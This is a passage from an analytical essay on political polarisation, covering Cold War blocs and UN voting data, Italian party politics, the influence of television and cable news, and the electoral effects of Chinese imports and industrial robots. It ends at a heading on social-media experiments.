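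These results are weak evidence about the Cold War in particular. Two-thirds of the years in the study count as bipolar in power, and most of them came before nuclear weapons existed. The results also depend on how one counts. Haas (1970) had concluded that bipolarity brings fewer but longer wars, nearly the reverse of Wayman's finding. Bueno de Mesquita counted clusters among all states, not only the great powers, and in his data for 1960 a cluster of Finland and Mongolia had the same weight as NATO. He found the 1950s to be one of the four most multipolar decades, while on Wayman's count they were the most bipolar since Napoleon.

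Waltz was probably right that a superpower can restrain its allies more easily than a state that depends on its allies can. Wayman's account of two tight clusters is more useful for studying divided publics, though. Such clusters leave no intermediaries on tolerable terms with both sides and no issues on which opponents are allied, whereas the Dutch pillars of the 1930s had both.

### How governments lined up at the United Nations

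Votes in the UN General Assembly show where governments stood each year. In *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*, Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017) used them to track each country's position from 1946 to 2012 on a single line representing attitudes to the American-led liberal order. They call this position the country's ideal point.

The method assumes that each resolution has two cut-points, which separate the governments likely to vote yes, abstain and vote no. If the cut-points are −0.5 and 0.8, a government with an ideal point of −1 will probably vote yes, one at 0 will probably abstain and one at 2 will probably vote no. The model finds the ideal points and cut-points that best fit all the votes together, giving more weight to resolutions that separate countries clearly. The distance between two countries is the difference between their ideal points,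 so the first and last governments in this example are 3 apart. In practice, distances run from 0 to about 5.4, according to *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (2025).

A simple percentage of shared votes is easier to understand but can mislead badly. In the session that began in autumn 1989, the average member agreed with the United States on 17 per cent of votes and with the Soviet Union on 95 per cent, even though the Soviet empire in Eastern Europe was falling apart, according to the *Report on Voting Practices At the United Nations 44th General Assembly* by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. The figures partly reflect an agenda full of resolutions that developing countries supported and Moscow was happy to back. Airaudo, de Soyres and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring Geopolitical Fragmentation* that a percentage cannot show whether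 a country's views or the assembly's agenda has changed. Bailey and colleagues deal with this by using resolutions that recur in identical form from one session to the next as fixed points of comparison.

The ideal points put the two superpowers at opposite ends of the line throughout the Cold War, and a different method gives the same main division. Macon, Mucha and Porter (2010), in *Community Structure in the United Nations General Assembly*, counted how often each pair of countries voted alike and searched for groups whose members agreed with one another more than their general voting habits would predict. Before 1990, they usually found an Eastern and a Western group. In the 1956–57 session, only five countries, among them Finland and Japan, switched sides when they varied the method's settings over a range.

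The Eastern group was much looser than a bloc, however. Macon and colleagues looked for finer divisions in the same session and found that the group split into countries that voted no on 43 per cent of resolutions and countries that voted no on only 9 per cent but abstained on 34 per cent. The latter were probably mostly neutral states that did not want to join either side. *Bayesian Mean-parameterized Nonnegative Binary Matrix Factorization* (2018), a statistics paper that uses the votes of 1946–1990 as a test case, finds a Western group, a Soviet group and two non-aligned groups, one Latin American and one Asian-African.

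Poorer countries also disagreed with richer ones over colonialism and the terms of trade. Bailey and Voeten (2018), in *A two-dimensional analysis of seventy years of United Nations voting*, find that this North–South conflict formed a stable second dimension of voting from the mid-1960s to the mid-1980s. Lees (2023), in *The endurance of the G77 in international relations*, argues that developing countries shared an ideology that came from the experience of colonial rule and has outlasted the Cold War. So even the Cold War, the standard example of a two-sided world, included a large third group with its own views, and "two blocs" describes the strongest states and their allies.

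UN votes are a limited record of relations between states. *Disunited Nations* (2018) points out that in 1974, the year Turkey invaded Cyprus, the ideal points estimated from votes for Greece (0.68) and Turkey (0.42) were the closest of any two NATO members, although their speeches at the UN that year were openly hostile. Votes also don't measure citizens' views. In 1992 Russia's position was between those of New Zealand and Japan, according to Game Theory 101's *Ideology in the United Nations General Assembly*. This reflected a change of government over the previous three years, not an equally large change in Russians' views.

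### Mirror images and a nuclear exercise

Few people on either side could compare the two blocs for themselves. Soviet transmitters jammed Western radio stations for most of the time from the late 1940s to the late 1980s, and ordinary Soviet citizens could rarely travel to the West. Russians and Americans must have had almost no news sources in common.

The psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who spoke Russian, visited the Soviet Union in the summer of 1960 and talked to strangers in parks, restaurants and taxis. In *The Mirror Image in Soviet-American Relations* (1961), he reported that Russians described the United States much as Americans described the Soviet Union. Each side saw the other as an untrustworthy aggressor whose policy was close to madness, and thought the other's government exploited and deceived its people, most of whom did not really support it.

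Bronfenbrenner also described American schoolchildren who were shown photographs of Russian roads lined with young trees. When asked why the Russians had planted them, the children suggested that the trees blocked the view beyond the road or made work for prisoners. They said American roads had trees for shade. The children drew opposite conclusions from the same evidence depending on which country it came from, so more photographs would not have helped. This is closer to mutual incomprehension than anything a perception-gap survey measures.

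The study has obvious limits as evidence. One man talked to whoever would talk to him, in a police state where candour with a foreigner could be dangerous, and he reported no percentages. The two sides' pictures of each other were similar, but that doesn't mean they were equally false. The Soviet government did imprison its critics and did not allow contested elections. The claim about popular support is the most interesting of the five, because each side believed that the other's citizens secretly agreed with it. That belief makes it easier to dislike a government without disliking the nation, and it makes compromise look unnecessary, since the other regime seems bound to collapse. Bronfenbrenner, however, came away convinced that most of the Russians he met sincerely supported their system.

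In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security service, began asking its officers abroad to report signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack, such as lights burning late in government offices. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, later said that his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming but reported the signs anyway because Moscow wanted them. Relations between the blocs were very bad in 1983. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and NATO was about to station new American missiles in West Germany.

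In November of that year, NATO headquarters staff rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an annual exercise called Able Archer. Soviet commanders put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. How close this came to war is still disputed. An American intelligence estimate of May 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war. But a 1990 review by an American presidential advisory board, declassified in 2015, concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put relations on a "hair trigger". The historian Simon Miles, drawing on East European archives, argued in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that the Warsaw Pact followed Able Archer closely and understood that it was an exercise.

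Miles seems to have the better case that Soviet leaders were not about to strike, since nobody has produced evidence that they considered it. But important Soviet files remain closed, and an alert can lead to an accident without leaders deciding to attack. Even if Miles is right, the episode is awkward for Waltz. Each superpower had only one serious rival to study and had studied it for almost forty years. Yet a week after the exercise, Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that someone ought to tell them the United States had no such intention.

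### Parties too alike to choose between

The American parties were closer together in these years than they had been at the start of the century or have been since. The usual evidence is NOMINATE, a set of scores that the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed from roll-call votes in Congress. It works on much the same principle as the UN ideal points and places members on a line from about −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). In the 1950s and 1960s, the average House Democrat and the average House Republican were a little under half a point apart, roughly half of today's distance. The two parties also overlapped. As late as 1982, *National Journal* ratings placed 344 of the 435 House members between the most liberal Republican and the most conservative Democrat.

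Many experts at the time thought American parties were too alike. In 1950 a committee of the American Political Science Association, under E. E. Schattschneider, published *Toward a More Responsible Two-Party System*. It complained that voters could not tell what they would get by choosing one party over the other, and it asked for parties with distinct programmes and enough discipline to carry them out. The committee feared that frustration with vague parties would push voters towards extremes of left and right, and it did not expect clearer parties to divide the country. American parties have since become about as distinct and disciplined as the committee wished. It was right that voters find it easier to choose between distinct parties, but it badly underestimated the hostility between the parties' supporters, which has risen along with the change.

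The sociologist Daniel Bell gave the period its slogan with *The End of Ideology* (1960), though his claim was narrower than the title. He argued that, after Stalin's purges and the Second World War, Western intellectuals had lost faith in the grand programmes of the nineteenth century and broadly agreed on a welfare state, a mixed economy and political pluralism. He added that new ideologies of industrialisation and nationalism were emerging in Asia and Africa, which fits how those countries voted separately at the UN.

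It is harder to say what ordinary voters had agreed on. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse examined interviews from 1956 in which Americans explained what they liked and disliked about the parties and candidates. Only 2.5 per cent clearly relied on an ideological scale such as liberal and conservative. Another 9 per cent mentioned one but didn't depend on it much or perhaps didn't understand it. Some 42 per cent talked about benefits to groups such as farmers or workers, 24 per cent credited or blamed the parties for good and bad times, and more than a fifth offered no political content.

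Converse also tested whether opinions went together. If people hold a connected ideology, their view on federal aid to schools should help predict their view on public housing. On a scale where 1 means perfect prediction, the average association between pairs of domestic issues was 0.53 among candidates for Congress in 1958 and 0.23 among the public. When researchers interviewed the same members of the public again two and four years later, many had changed their answers in ways that looked random.

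Vague survey questions explain some of this. Christopher Achen (1975) showed that they produce unstable answers even from people with settled opinions, and once he corrected for this, opinions appeared much steadier. Converse's respondents had also lived through a decade in which the parties gave them few clear cues. But the gap between candidates and the public is too large for wording alone to explain. Most Americans of the 1950s had never sorted themselves into ideological camps or reasoned their way to Bell's consensus, so the calm of the period came partly from a lack of interest.

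### Conflicts that ran across the parties

The United States fired teachers and civil servants for suspected Communist sympathies. Senator Joseph McCarthy claimed in February 1950 that Communists were working in the State Department, and he kept making such accusations until the Senate censured him in December 1954. In a large survey that year for *Communism, Conformity, and Civil Liberties*, Samuel Stouffer found that only 27 per cent of Americans would let an admitted Communist give a speech in their town and 6 per cent would let one teach in a college. Yet fewer than 1 per cent mentioned Communism when he asked what they worried about. Supporters of both parties shared this intolerance, so a measure of overlap between Democrats and Republicans would have made it look like harmony.

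McCarthyism was useful to Republicans because it cut across the main party division. Most voters sided with Democrats on economic questions, and Wayman remarks in passing that Republican politicians used red scares, and later "law and order", to win some of them over. The tactic sometimes worked, and it embittered politics. Cross-cutting issues therefore do not always calm politics, because a losing party has a reason to inflame them.

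Race was the largest such issue. The Democratic Party contained both northern liberals, including many Black voters, and the white South, where state laws imposed segregation and kept most Black citizens from voting. In Mississippi, fewer than 7 per cent of eligible Black adults were registered before the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Congress avoided effective civil rights laws for decades, partly because Democratic leaders wanted to hold their party together. When the Senate passed the Civil Rights Act in 1964, Democrats voted for it by 46 to 21 and Republicans by 27 to 6. This division barely registered as distance between the parties because it was mainly within the Democratic Party. The distance between the parties was therefore low at mid-century partly because Black southerners were excluded from politics.

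By 1968 the conflict had spread to the streets. Riots broke out in more than a hundred American cities after the murder of Martin Luther King in April, and in August police beat demonstrators against the Vietnam War outside the Democratic convention in Chicago. In France, students fought the police in May and millions of workers went on strike. George Wallace, the segregationist former governor of Alabama, ran for president claiming there was not a dime's worth of difference between the Democrats and Republicans, and won 13.5 per cent of the vote and five southern states. If polarisation were measured only by the distance between parties, America would seem less divided in 1968 than in many other years.

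### Italy, where the Cold War ran through parliament

Italy belonged to the Western bloc, but its second-largest party opposed this. The Italian Communist Party won 22.6 per cent of the vote in 1953 and 34.4 per cent in 1976, the best result of any Communist party in Western Europe. The Christian Democrats took part in every government of the period, while the Communists held no ministry after May 1947. Communists and Catholics each had their own newspaper, trade union, cooperatives and summer festivals, much as the German milieus had in the 1920s.

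The political scientist Giovanni Sartori called this system polarised pluralism in a 1966 essay and in *Parties and Party Systems* (1976). Five or more parties matter, and at least one is anti-system, meaning that it rejects the legitimacy of the regime. The government has opponents on both sides, in Italy the Communists on the left and the neo-fascists on the right, who could never combine to replace it. A party in the centre therefore governs permanently. Because the opposition never expects to take office, it can promise anything. Sartori thought the result was centrifugal, meaning that voters would drift from the centre towards the extremes, as they had in Weimar Germany.

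Sartori's way of counting parties corrects the fault that made the effective number misleading for Germany in 1932. A party counts if a governing coalition might need it (coalition potential), or if it is large enough to change how the others compete even though none of them will govern with it (blackmail potential). Italy's effective number of parties by vote share was about 3.5 in 1976, which would be unremarkable in a country whose parties all bargained with one another. Sartori's count shows that more than a third of Italian voters had chosen parties that no one would admit to the cabinet.

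The prediction proved less accurate than the description. The Communist vote did grow, but the party moved towards the centre at the same time. In 1973 its leader, Enrico Berlinguer, proposed a "historic compromise" with the Christian Democrats. Three years later he accepted Italy's membership of NATO, and from 1976 to 1979 the Communists kept a Christian Democratic government in office, at first by abstaining. Paolo Farneti argued in *The Italian Party System* (1985) that the pull was towards the centre for much of the period. In 1978, just as the Communists formally joined the government's majority, the Red Brigades, a left-wing terrorist group, kidnapped the former prime minister Aldo Moro and later murdered him. Both the Communists and the Christian Democrats refused to negotiate with the kidnappers.

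Farneti's reading fits what happened after about 1970 better than Sartori's does. Local government may have helped, since Communists ran cities such as Bologna and had to balance budgets there. Italy's citizens were deeply separated, but its leaders were willing to deal with one another when it mattered, as Dutch leaders were and German leaders in 1932 were not.

### Did a common enemy unite Americans?

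A popular explanation for the American consensus is that fear of the Soviet Union held the parties together, and that they moved apart after the Soviet collapse. Some politicians now hope that rivalry with China, including the race to build AI, will unite Americans again.

In *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (2021), Rachel Myrick tested two ways in which a foreign threat could reduce polarisation. It might give politicians of both parties information about an adversary that leads them to the same conclusion, or it might remind people that they are Americans before they are Democrats or Republicans. To test the first, Myrick analysed speeches in Congress by computer to see whether the parties talked about foreign adversaries in more similar terms when threats rose. To test the second, she used opinion polls to see whether supporters of the two parties disliked each other less at those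 times. She also ran a survey experiment that made a threat from China more prominent to some respondents. None of the three tests gave the theory much support. How Americans responded to a threat depended largely on how divided they already were.

The timing also does not fit the theory. Most of the fall in distance between the parties took place before 1947, while the United States was largely keeping out of European quarrels. The distance began to grow again in the late 1970s and kept growing through the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the war scare of 1983. Myrick's study does not rule out a brief rallying effect after an attack, and no modern experiment can reproduce twenty years of living with the fear of nuclear war. The Soviet threat probably narrowed disagreement over foreign policy until Vietnam, but it does not explain agreement on other issues well, and McCarthy showed that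 politicians could use the same threat against their domestic rivals.

### Three channels and a captive audience

The share of American homes with a television rose from 9 per cent in 1950 to 87 per cent in 1960. Most viewers could choose among three national networks, all of which wanted the largest possible audience and had no commercial reason to offend half of it. Federal rules also required stations to present contrasting views on controversial issues.

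Television reached some cities years before others, in part because the government stopped issuing new station licences between 1948 and 1952. *Media and Polarization* (2013), by Filipe Campante and Daniel Hojman, compared members of Congress from places that already had television with those from places still waiting for it, and found that television made their voting records less extreme. The licensing delay had little to do with a district's politics, so this is reasonably good evidence that television was a cause. Exposure to radio was also associated with less polarisation, although much depended on who was speaking, as the German stations and Father Coughlin had shown in the 1930s.

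Markus Prior's *Post-Broadcast Democracy* (2007) argues instead that television moderated the electorate by drawing more people to vote, without changing anyone's opinions. In the early evening all three networks showed the news at about the same time, and people who would have preferred a comedy watched it because nothing else was on. They learned a little about politics, and some voted as a result. Since people with little interest in politics tend to be weak partisans, their votes made elections less partisan.

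The two accounts differ on turnout, so they can be tested against it. Prior's account requires television to have brought uninterested people to the polls, and he reports signs of this among less educated voters. Campante and Hojman found that turnout fell where television arrived, as Matthew Gentzkow had in *Television and Voter Turnout* (2006). Campante and Hojman infer that television moderated people's views and that politicians followed. The turnout evidence favours their account for the 1950s, but Prior's point about the captive audience does not depend on it. A viewer in 1965 could avoid the other side's arguments only by switching off the set. A person using a chatbot never has to sit through the news while waiting for something else, so AI could give everybody similar answers and still not reproduce this part of the broadcast era.

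Television cannot have created the American consensus, because the parties were already close when hardly anyone owned a set, though it may at most have prolonged it. Italy is a useful comparison because it was also in NATO and had even less choice of programmes. The state broadcaster, which Christian Democrats controlled, ran the only television channel from 1954 to 1961 and added just one more in the next decade, yet the Communist vote rose over the same years.

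## After 1990: party sorting, cable news, trade shocks and robots

After the Cold War, the United States kept the same two parties, but their supporters came to dislike each other much more. In most of Western Europe, the number of parties grew, and hostility between their supporters rose in some countries and fell in others.

*Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, by Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, combines 149 surveys from twelve rich democracies to measure how much more warmly people rate their own party than its rivals. On a scale from 0 to 100, the American gap grew from 27.4 points in 1978 to 56.3 in 2020. The linear trend across all 17 American surveys is a rise of 5.6 points per decade, the steepest of the twelve countries. The gap also grew in Switzerland, France, Denmark, Canada and New Zealand, but shrank in Japan, Australia, Britain, Norway, Sweden and Germany.

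These long-run averages hide a change of direction after 2000, when the trend was upward everywhere except Britain and Germany, and the American trend steepened from 2.8 to 9.3 points per decade. But outside the United States and Germany, the later trends are based on only three to seven surveys per country, and none is statistically distinguishable from zero. In the most recent American interviews, from 2024, the average rating of the opposite party had fallen another five points since 2016.

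### More parties in Europe

Europe Elects (2022), a polling website, found that the effective number of parties was increasing in almost all European democracies. *The Ever-Changing and Ever-Stable Dutch Party System* (Otjes and de Lange, 2025) reports that it has reached a historic high in the Netherlands. Applying the formula to seats in the Dutch parliament gives 3.8 for 1989, 8.5 for 2021 and 8.2 for October 2025, when no party won more than 26 of the 150 seats. In Canada, however, the number by votes fell from 3.8 in 2021 to 2.7 in 2025, according to the Electoral Reform Society's *What can the Effective Number of Parties tell us about First Past the Post?*

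The table shows the hostility trends alongside the effective number of parties in four countries. The party figures for countries other than Canada in 2025 come from applying 1/Σp² to official vote shares, counting Germany's Christian Democrats and their Bavarian sister party as one party.

| Country | Hostility, points per decade, whole period | Hostility, points per decade, after 2000 | Effective number of parties, about 1990 | Effective number of parties, latest |
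|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +5.6 | +9.3 | 2.0 (1988) | 2.1 (2024) |
| Canada | +1.5 | +4.7 | 3.0 (1988) | 2.7 (2025) |
| Britain | −1.1 | −0.1 | 3.1 (1992) | 4.8 (2024) |
| Germany | −3.7 | −2.4 | 3.1 (1990) | 5.7 (2025) |

Hostility rose in the two countries where the number of parties hardly changed and fell in the two where it grew. Fragmentation and hostility can therefore move in opposite directions. But four countries are too few to establish a rule, and the German surveys end before the radical-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) doubled its vote to 20.8 per cent in 2025.

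America has therefore moved towards two hostile camps, while Europe has moved towards many parties. Europe resembles the Netherlands of the 1930s if those parties will govern together, and Weimar Germany if they won't. Germany has become harder to govern by Sartori's test, because every other party in parliament refuses to form a coalition with the AfD.

### Sorting or real divergence

Political scientists have argued for twenty years about whether ordinary Americans' views have moved apart or whether people have only changed parties. In *Culture War?* (2005), written with Samuel Abrams and Jeremy Pope, Morris Fiorina argued that most Americans still held moderate views but politicians had become more extreme. Moderate voters who must choose between two extreme candidates will look polarised on election day. Fiorina attributed most of the growing distance between the parties' supporters to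 sorting, in which liberals move to the Democratic Party and conservatives to the Republican Party.

Alan Abramowitz replied in *The Disappearing Center* (2010) that the moderates in Fiorina's surveys were mostly people who paid little attention to politics. Americans who voted, gave money and followed the news held widely differing views, and their numbers were growing. In his account, politicians had become more extreme partly because their most active supporters had.

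A measure that ignores party helps to separate the two claims, because switching parties does not change a person's score. *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) uses one from the Pew Research Center, which asks people to choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on each of ten topics. Each left-leaning choice counts −1 and each right-leaning choice +1. The share of Americans scoring between −2 and 2 fell from 48.7 per cent in 2004 to 37.6 per cent in 2015, so something besides party labels changed, as Abramowitz maintained.

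However, Pew largely recorded a rise in consistency, the quality that Converse found so rare in the 1950s, and the score does not show that anyone became extreme. Suppose the public splits evenly on all ten topics. If people's answers to different questions are unrelated, about 66 per cent of people will score between −2 and 2. If everyone instead gives ten left-leaning or ten right-leaning answers, nobody will score in that range, although the public still splits evenly on every topic and no opinion on any topic has become more extreme.

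Fiorina was probably right that most people's views on particular issues are not extreme, but Abramowitz was right that the change goes beyond sorting. Sorting also affects whether the camps can understand each other, because a voter who agrees with one party on all ten out of ten topics has fewer reasons to listen to the other party than a voter who agrees on six.

Autor and colleagues note that, in surveys, hostility toward the other party rose sharply from the mid-1990s, while disagreement on issues did not rise sharply until the mid-2000s. This timing suggests that disagreement did not start the hostility.

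### What partisans get wrong about each other

Both sides also overestimate how many of their opponents hold extreme views, as *The Perception Gap* found, and misjudge who their opponents are. In *The Parties in Our Heads* (2018), Douglas Ahler and Gaurav Sood found that Americans on average thought 32 per cent of Democrats were lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender, when the true figure was about 6 per cent. They thought 38 per cent of Republicans earned more than $250,000 a year, when about 2 per cent did.

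People overestimate the size of most small groups, so these errors partly reflect a general difficulty with percentages. But Ahler and Sood tested for this and concluded that the errors were specific to the parties. When they gave people the true figures, people saw the other party's supporters as less extreme and felt less distant from them. That makes these mistakes easier to correct than the ones Bronfenbrenner found in 1960, when children explained away a photograph of trees.

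Following the news more does not seem to narrow the gap. In *The Perception Gap*, people who followed the news most of the time had gaps nearly three times as large as those of people who followed it only now and then. This may be because strong partisans follow the news more closely, so the comparison cannot show what effect the news itself has.

### Cable news and the age of the angriest

Fox News began broadcasting in 1996. Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, measured its influence using its channel number, which varied from place to place. Viewers who flick through channels tend to start with the low numbers, so a channel at 25 gets a larger audience than the same channel at 65. Local cable companies had assigned Fox's number largely by which slots were free when it launched. If those assignments had nothing to do with local politics, comparing places with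 low and high numbers is a natural experiment.

In 2008, people who watched Fox News for an extra 2.5 minutes a week because it had a lower channel number became 0.3 percentage points more likely to vote Republican. Martin and Yurukoglu built a model in which people choose channels that suit their views and the channels also shift those views. In this model, removing Fox News would have lowered the Republican presidential vote by 0.46 points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. Cable news also accounts for about two-thirds of the growth in public polarisation in those years in the model.

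The 0.3-point estimate is much more trustworthy than the model's totals, which probably exaggerate the effect because they extrapolate from a few extra minutes of viewing to the whole audience. Barack Obama won in 2008 by about 7 points. If another 6.34 points had moved from the Republicans to him, he would have won by about 20, a larger margin than Ronald Reagan's in 1984. Fox's prime-time audience was also small, averaging 2 per cent of homes with a television in November 2016, according to the viewing figures in Autor and colleagues.

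The internet, the other new medium of the period, was probably not the main cause of polarisation, though many people blamed it. Polarisation grew more among Americans who used it less. *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2017) combines eight measures of polarisation into an index. The index rose more among Americans over 65 than among those aged 18 to 39, as did seven of the eight measures separately. The comparison covers 1996 to 2016 and uses face-to-face interviews, which do not miss people who are offline (Brown University, 2017). Similarly, *A note on internet use and the 2016 U.S. presidential election outcome* shows that Donald Trump beat the earlier Republican trend, if anything, among the groups least active online.

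The internet could still have influenced older people indirectly. Angry young users might push politicians and television channels towards more extreme positions, which might then affect viewers who never go online. In a Cato Institute brief, the same economists accept this possibility but calculate that such spillovers would have to be very large for the internet to be the main driver. The data also end in 2016, and experiments on social platforms have since tested the effects on individual users directly.

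Older Americans watch the most cable news, so their greater polarisation fits the cable explanation better. But cable cannot have started the rise in hostility, which was under way before 1996. Across the twelve democracies, hostility tended to grow more where the number of private 24-hour news channels grew more, but the association was not statistically significant. The strongest association was with the distance between politicians. With only twelve countries, even that association could reflect a third factor, and politicians may be following voters as well as leading them.

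### Chinese imports and the shift-share method

China's share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 4.8 per cent in 2000 to 15.1 per cent in 2010, and American factory towns lost jobs as a result. Autor and colleagues tested whether this also changed the towns' politics. They used a shift-share design, which combines each place's mix of industries (the shares) with what happened to each industry nationally (the shifts).

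The calculation begins with the growth in imports from China in each industry, divided by the size of the American market for that industry's goods in 1991. It then multiplies each industry's figure by the percentage of local jobs in that industry, and adds up the results:

Exposure = Σ (local share of jobs in the industry × growth of Chinese imports in the industry)

Two invented towns each have 15 per cent of their jobs in manufacturing. The first has 10 per cent of its jobs in furniture and 5 per cent in food processing, while the second has 1 per cent in furniture and 14 per cent in food processing. Chinese imports grow by an amount equal to 20 per cent of the furniture market and 1 per cent of the food market. The first town's exposure is 0.10 × 20 + 0.05 × 1 = 2.05, and the second's is 0.01 × 20 + 0.14 × 1 = 0.34. The first town therefore faces about six times as much Chinese competition,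 even though both have the same share of jobs in manufacturing.

Imports can also grow because Americans are buying more of everything, which would also help local factories. To remove this effect, Autor and colleagues calculated a second version of exposure from Chinese exports to eight other rich countries, using older employment figures. American demand should not influence how much furniture Germany or Japan buys from China, so the part the two versions share probably reflects China's growing competitiveness. The researchers then tested whether this part predicted political change, allowing for differences in region, population, earlier voting and the overall share of manufacturing jobs.

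Their main comparison is between a place at the 75th percentile of exposure and one at the 25th. By 2010 or 2012, the more exposed place differed as follows:

- Fox's share of the cable news audience grew about 5 percentage points more, although people did not watch more cable news in total.
- Campaign donations from the most liberal third of donors grew about 35 per cent more, and those from the most conservative third about 23 per cent more. Moderate donations showed no clear change.
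- The chance of electing a Republican to Congress rose 12 points more, even though the Republican share of the vote did not.

Republicans seem to have gained votes in close districts and lost them in safe ones, which would explain the apparent contradiction in the last result. The winners were mostly conservative Republicans, and moderate Democrats lost the most. The effect on presidential elections was modest, adding about one point to the Republican candidate's vote in both 2008 and 2016.

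### How far to trust the China results

The method assumes that, without Chinese import competition, towns that made furniture or toys would have followed the same political path as towns that made something else. Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham, Isaac Sorkin and Henry Swift found in *Bartik Instruments* (2020) that a few industries, including toys and computers, accounted for much of the result in the original research on the China shock and jobs. If the places that made those goods were changing politically for another reason, the method would attribute that change to Chinese imports.

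These results are more likely to be due to chance than the usual tests indicate, because towns with similar industries tend to go through other changes together. A thousand such towns therefore provide much less independent information than a thousand unrelated ones would. In *Shift-Share Designs*, Rodrigo Adão, Michal Kolesár and Eduardo Morales (2019) invented random shocks to industries and ran the usual tests on them. The tests should have found a significant effect 5 per cent of the time, but they found one up to 55 per cent of the time. Several of the political results only just pass the usual tests, or pass only a looser one. Autor and colleagues call their evidence "strong though not definitive".

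The timing also makes the role of trade uncertain. Most of the growth in Chinese competition was over by 2008, but the Republican gains in Congress appeared only in 2010, after the financial crisis and with the rise of the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement. Funke and colleagues found that far-right parties have historically gained after financial crises, so the crash may have turned an existing grievance into votes. If factory towns also suffered most in the crash, the shift-share method cannot easily separate the effects of trade and the crash.

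Like the comparison of German districts under austerity, this one shows how places differed, not how the whole country changed. Autor and colleagues once calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania in 2016, and with them the presidency, if import growth had been half as large. Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen (2018) concluded in *Political Machinery* that she would have won the same three states if the use of robots had not grown before the election. Both can be true because Trump won each state by less than one percentage point, so almost anything that helped him could have been decisive. Neither calculation shows that trade or robots explain most of his support.

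### Robots and the radical right

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019), in *We Were the Robots*, applied the same method to industrial robots, using 83 elections in fourteen European countries between 1993 and 2016. The shares were the proportion of each region's jobs in each industry before robots spread, and the shifts were the robots each industry then added per worker. Firms install more robots in good times, when voters may also be more content, so Anelli and colleagues predicted each country's robot use from the same industries in other countries. Regions more exposed to robots moved towards nationalist and radical-right parties. The left gained nothing, and mainstream left parties may have lost votes.

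The robots displaced few people. The average European region added 7.6 robots a year for every 100,000 workers. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated in *Robots and Jobs* (2020) that one more robot per thousand workers in the United States lowers the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points. If that held in Europe, twenty years at the average pace would have lowered it by about 0.3 points, far too little for the votes of displaced workers alone to explain the rise of the radical right.

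Automation could affect many more people by closing off jobs they would once have had. A man who loses a job in a car factory and becomes a cleaner would look safe from robots if researchers considered only his present occupation. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021), Anelli, Colantone and Stanig therefore estimated what work each person would probably have done in the early 1990s, given their age, sex, education and region. They weighted each possible occupation by how easily machines could replace it, and multiplied the total by the pace of robot adoption in the person's country. Across thirteen countries, people who scored higher on this measure were more likely to support the radical right.

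The score depends on age, sex, education and region, so it is high for men without degrees in old industrial areas, who might favour the radical right for reasons unrelated to robots. The 2021 study controls for hostility to immigrants, traditional values, fear of losing status and exposure to globalisation, and still finds a link between exposure to automation and support for the radical right. But exposure to automation also seems to make people more hostile to immigrants, so controlling for that hostility may remove part of the effect of automation. The regional results, which compare places within one country in one election, are less vulnerable to this objection. Together the two studies make it likely that robots helped the radical right, but they do not show that robots were a leading cause.

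### Why a lost job became a cultural vote

Workers who lose out to imports or machines may have reason to vote for higher benefits, and people in jobs at risk of automation do tell researchers that they want the government to reduce inequality. But many of them voted for parties whose main appeal was opposition to immigration, while some voted for those parties' opponents.

The contrast is clearest in the American results. More Chinese competition favoured conservative Republicans in counties with a white majority and liberal Democrats in the rest, where the liberal Democrats' chance of winning rose by 21.5 percentage points more by 2016 in the more exposed places. Only 281 of the study's 3,772 areas lack a white majority, and Autor and colleagues warn that splitting the data raises the risk of false results. Still, the split matches a wider change, as the distance between white and other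 Americans on the Pew score roughly doubled between 2004 and 2015.

One explanation is competition for public money. Lost jobs mean lower tax revenue and more people claiming benefits, and each group may back the party it expects to protect its share. Another is that economic shocks change which group people feel they belong to. In a model by Nicola Gennaioli and Guido Tabellini, voters can identify with a class or a culture. When globalisation divides nationalists from cosmopolitans, some poorer voters begin to identify with the nation instead of their class. They then want more protection from imports and less redistribution. Politicians can speed this up by campaigning on divisive issues.

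Autor and colleagues cannot decide between these explanations, but they point out that import competition also increased support for trade barriers, which the identity models predict and simple competition for public money does not. An experiment that Anelli and colleagues describe also favours the identity models. People who had to choose whom to lay off chose more immigrants when the reason was new labour-saving technology than when it was a general restructuring.

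The left had also become a less convincing alternative. Anelli and colleagues argue that tight budgets made promises of compensation hard to believe, and that mainstream parties of left and right had come to offer similar welfare policies. Trade unions, which had connected factory workers to left-wing parties, were losing members. Stanig told Dolan (2022), in *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, that the team suspected the decline of unions was one reason for the turn to the right and was still collecting data to test this. Interwar Germany offers some support for the idea, since Catholics and socialists, who had dense networks of organisations, resisted the Nazis better than Protestants whose communal ties were dissolving.

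Parties also offer different things in different places. Dolan reports that exposure to robots raised support for the radical left too, though by significantly less. In Greece, where foreign creditors demanded cuts during the crisis after 2009, the left-wing party Syriza won the January 2015 election. Dani Rodrik argued in *Populism and the Economics of Globalization* (2018) that voters turn left when they experience globalisation mainly as trade and foreign finance, and right when they experience it mainly as immigration. The China results do not fit this neatly, because an import shock helped the right in most of America.

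Radical-right parties in Eastern Europe are further to the left on economic policy than their Western counterparts. *The Electoral Coalition of the Radical Right in Western Europe* attributes this to communism, which linked economic protection with cultural conservatism there. A worker who wants both protection from the market and traditional values can therefore find them in one party, without the choice that Western voters face.

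## The social media years: what experiments found

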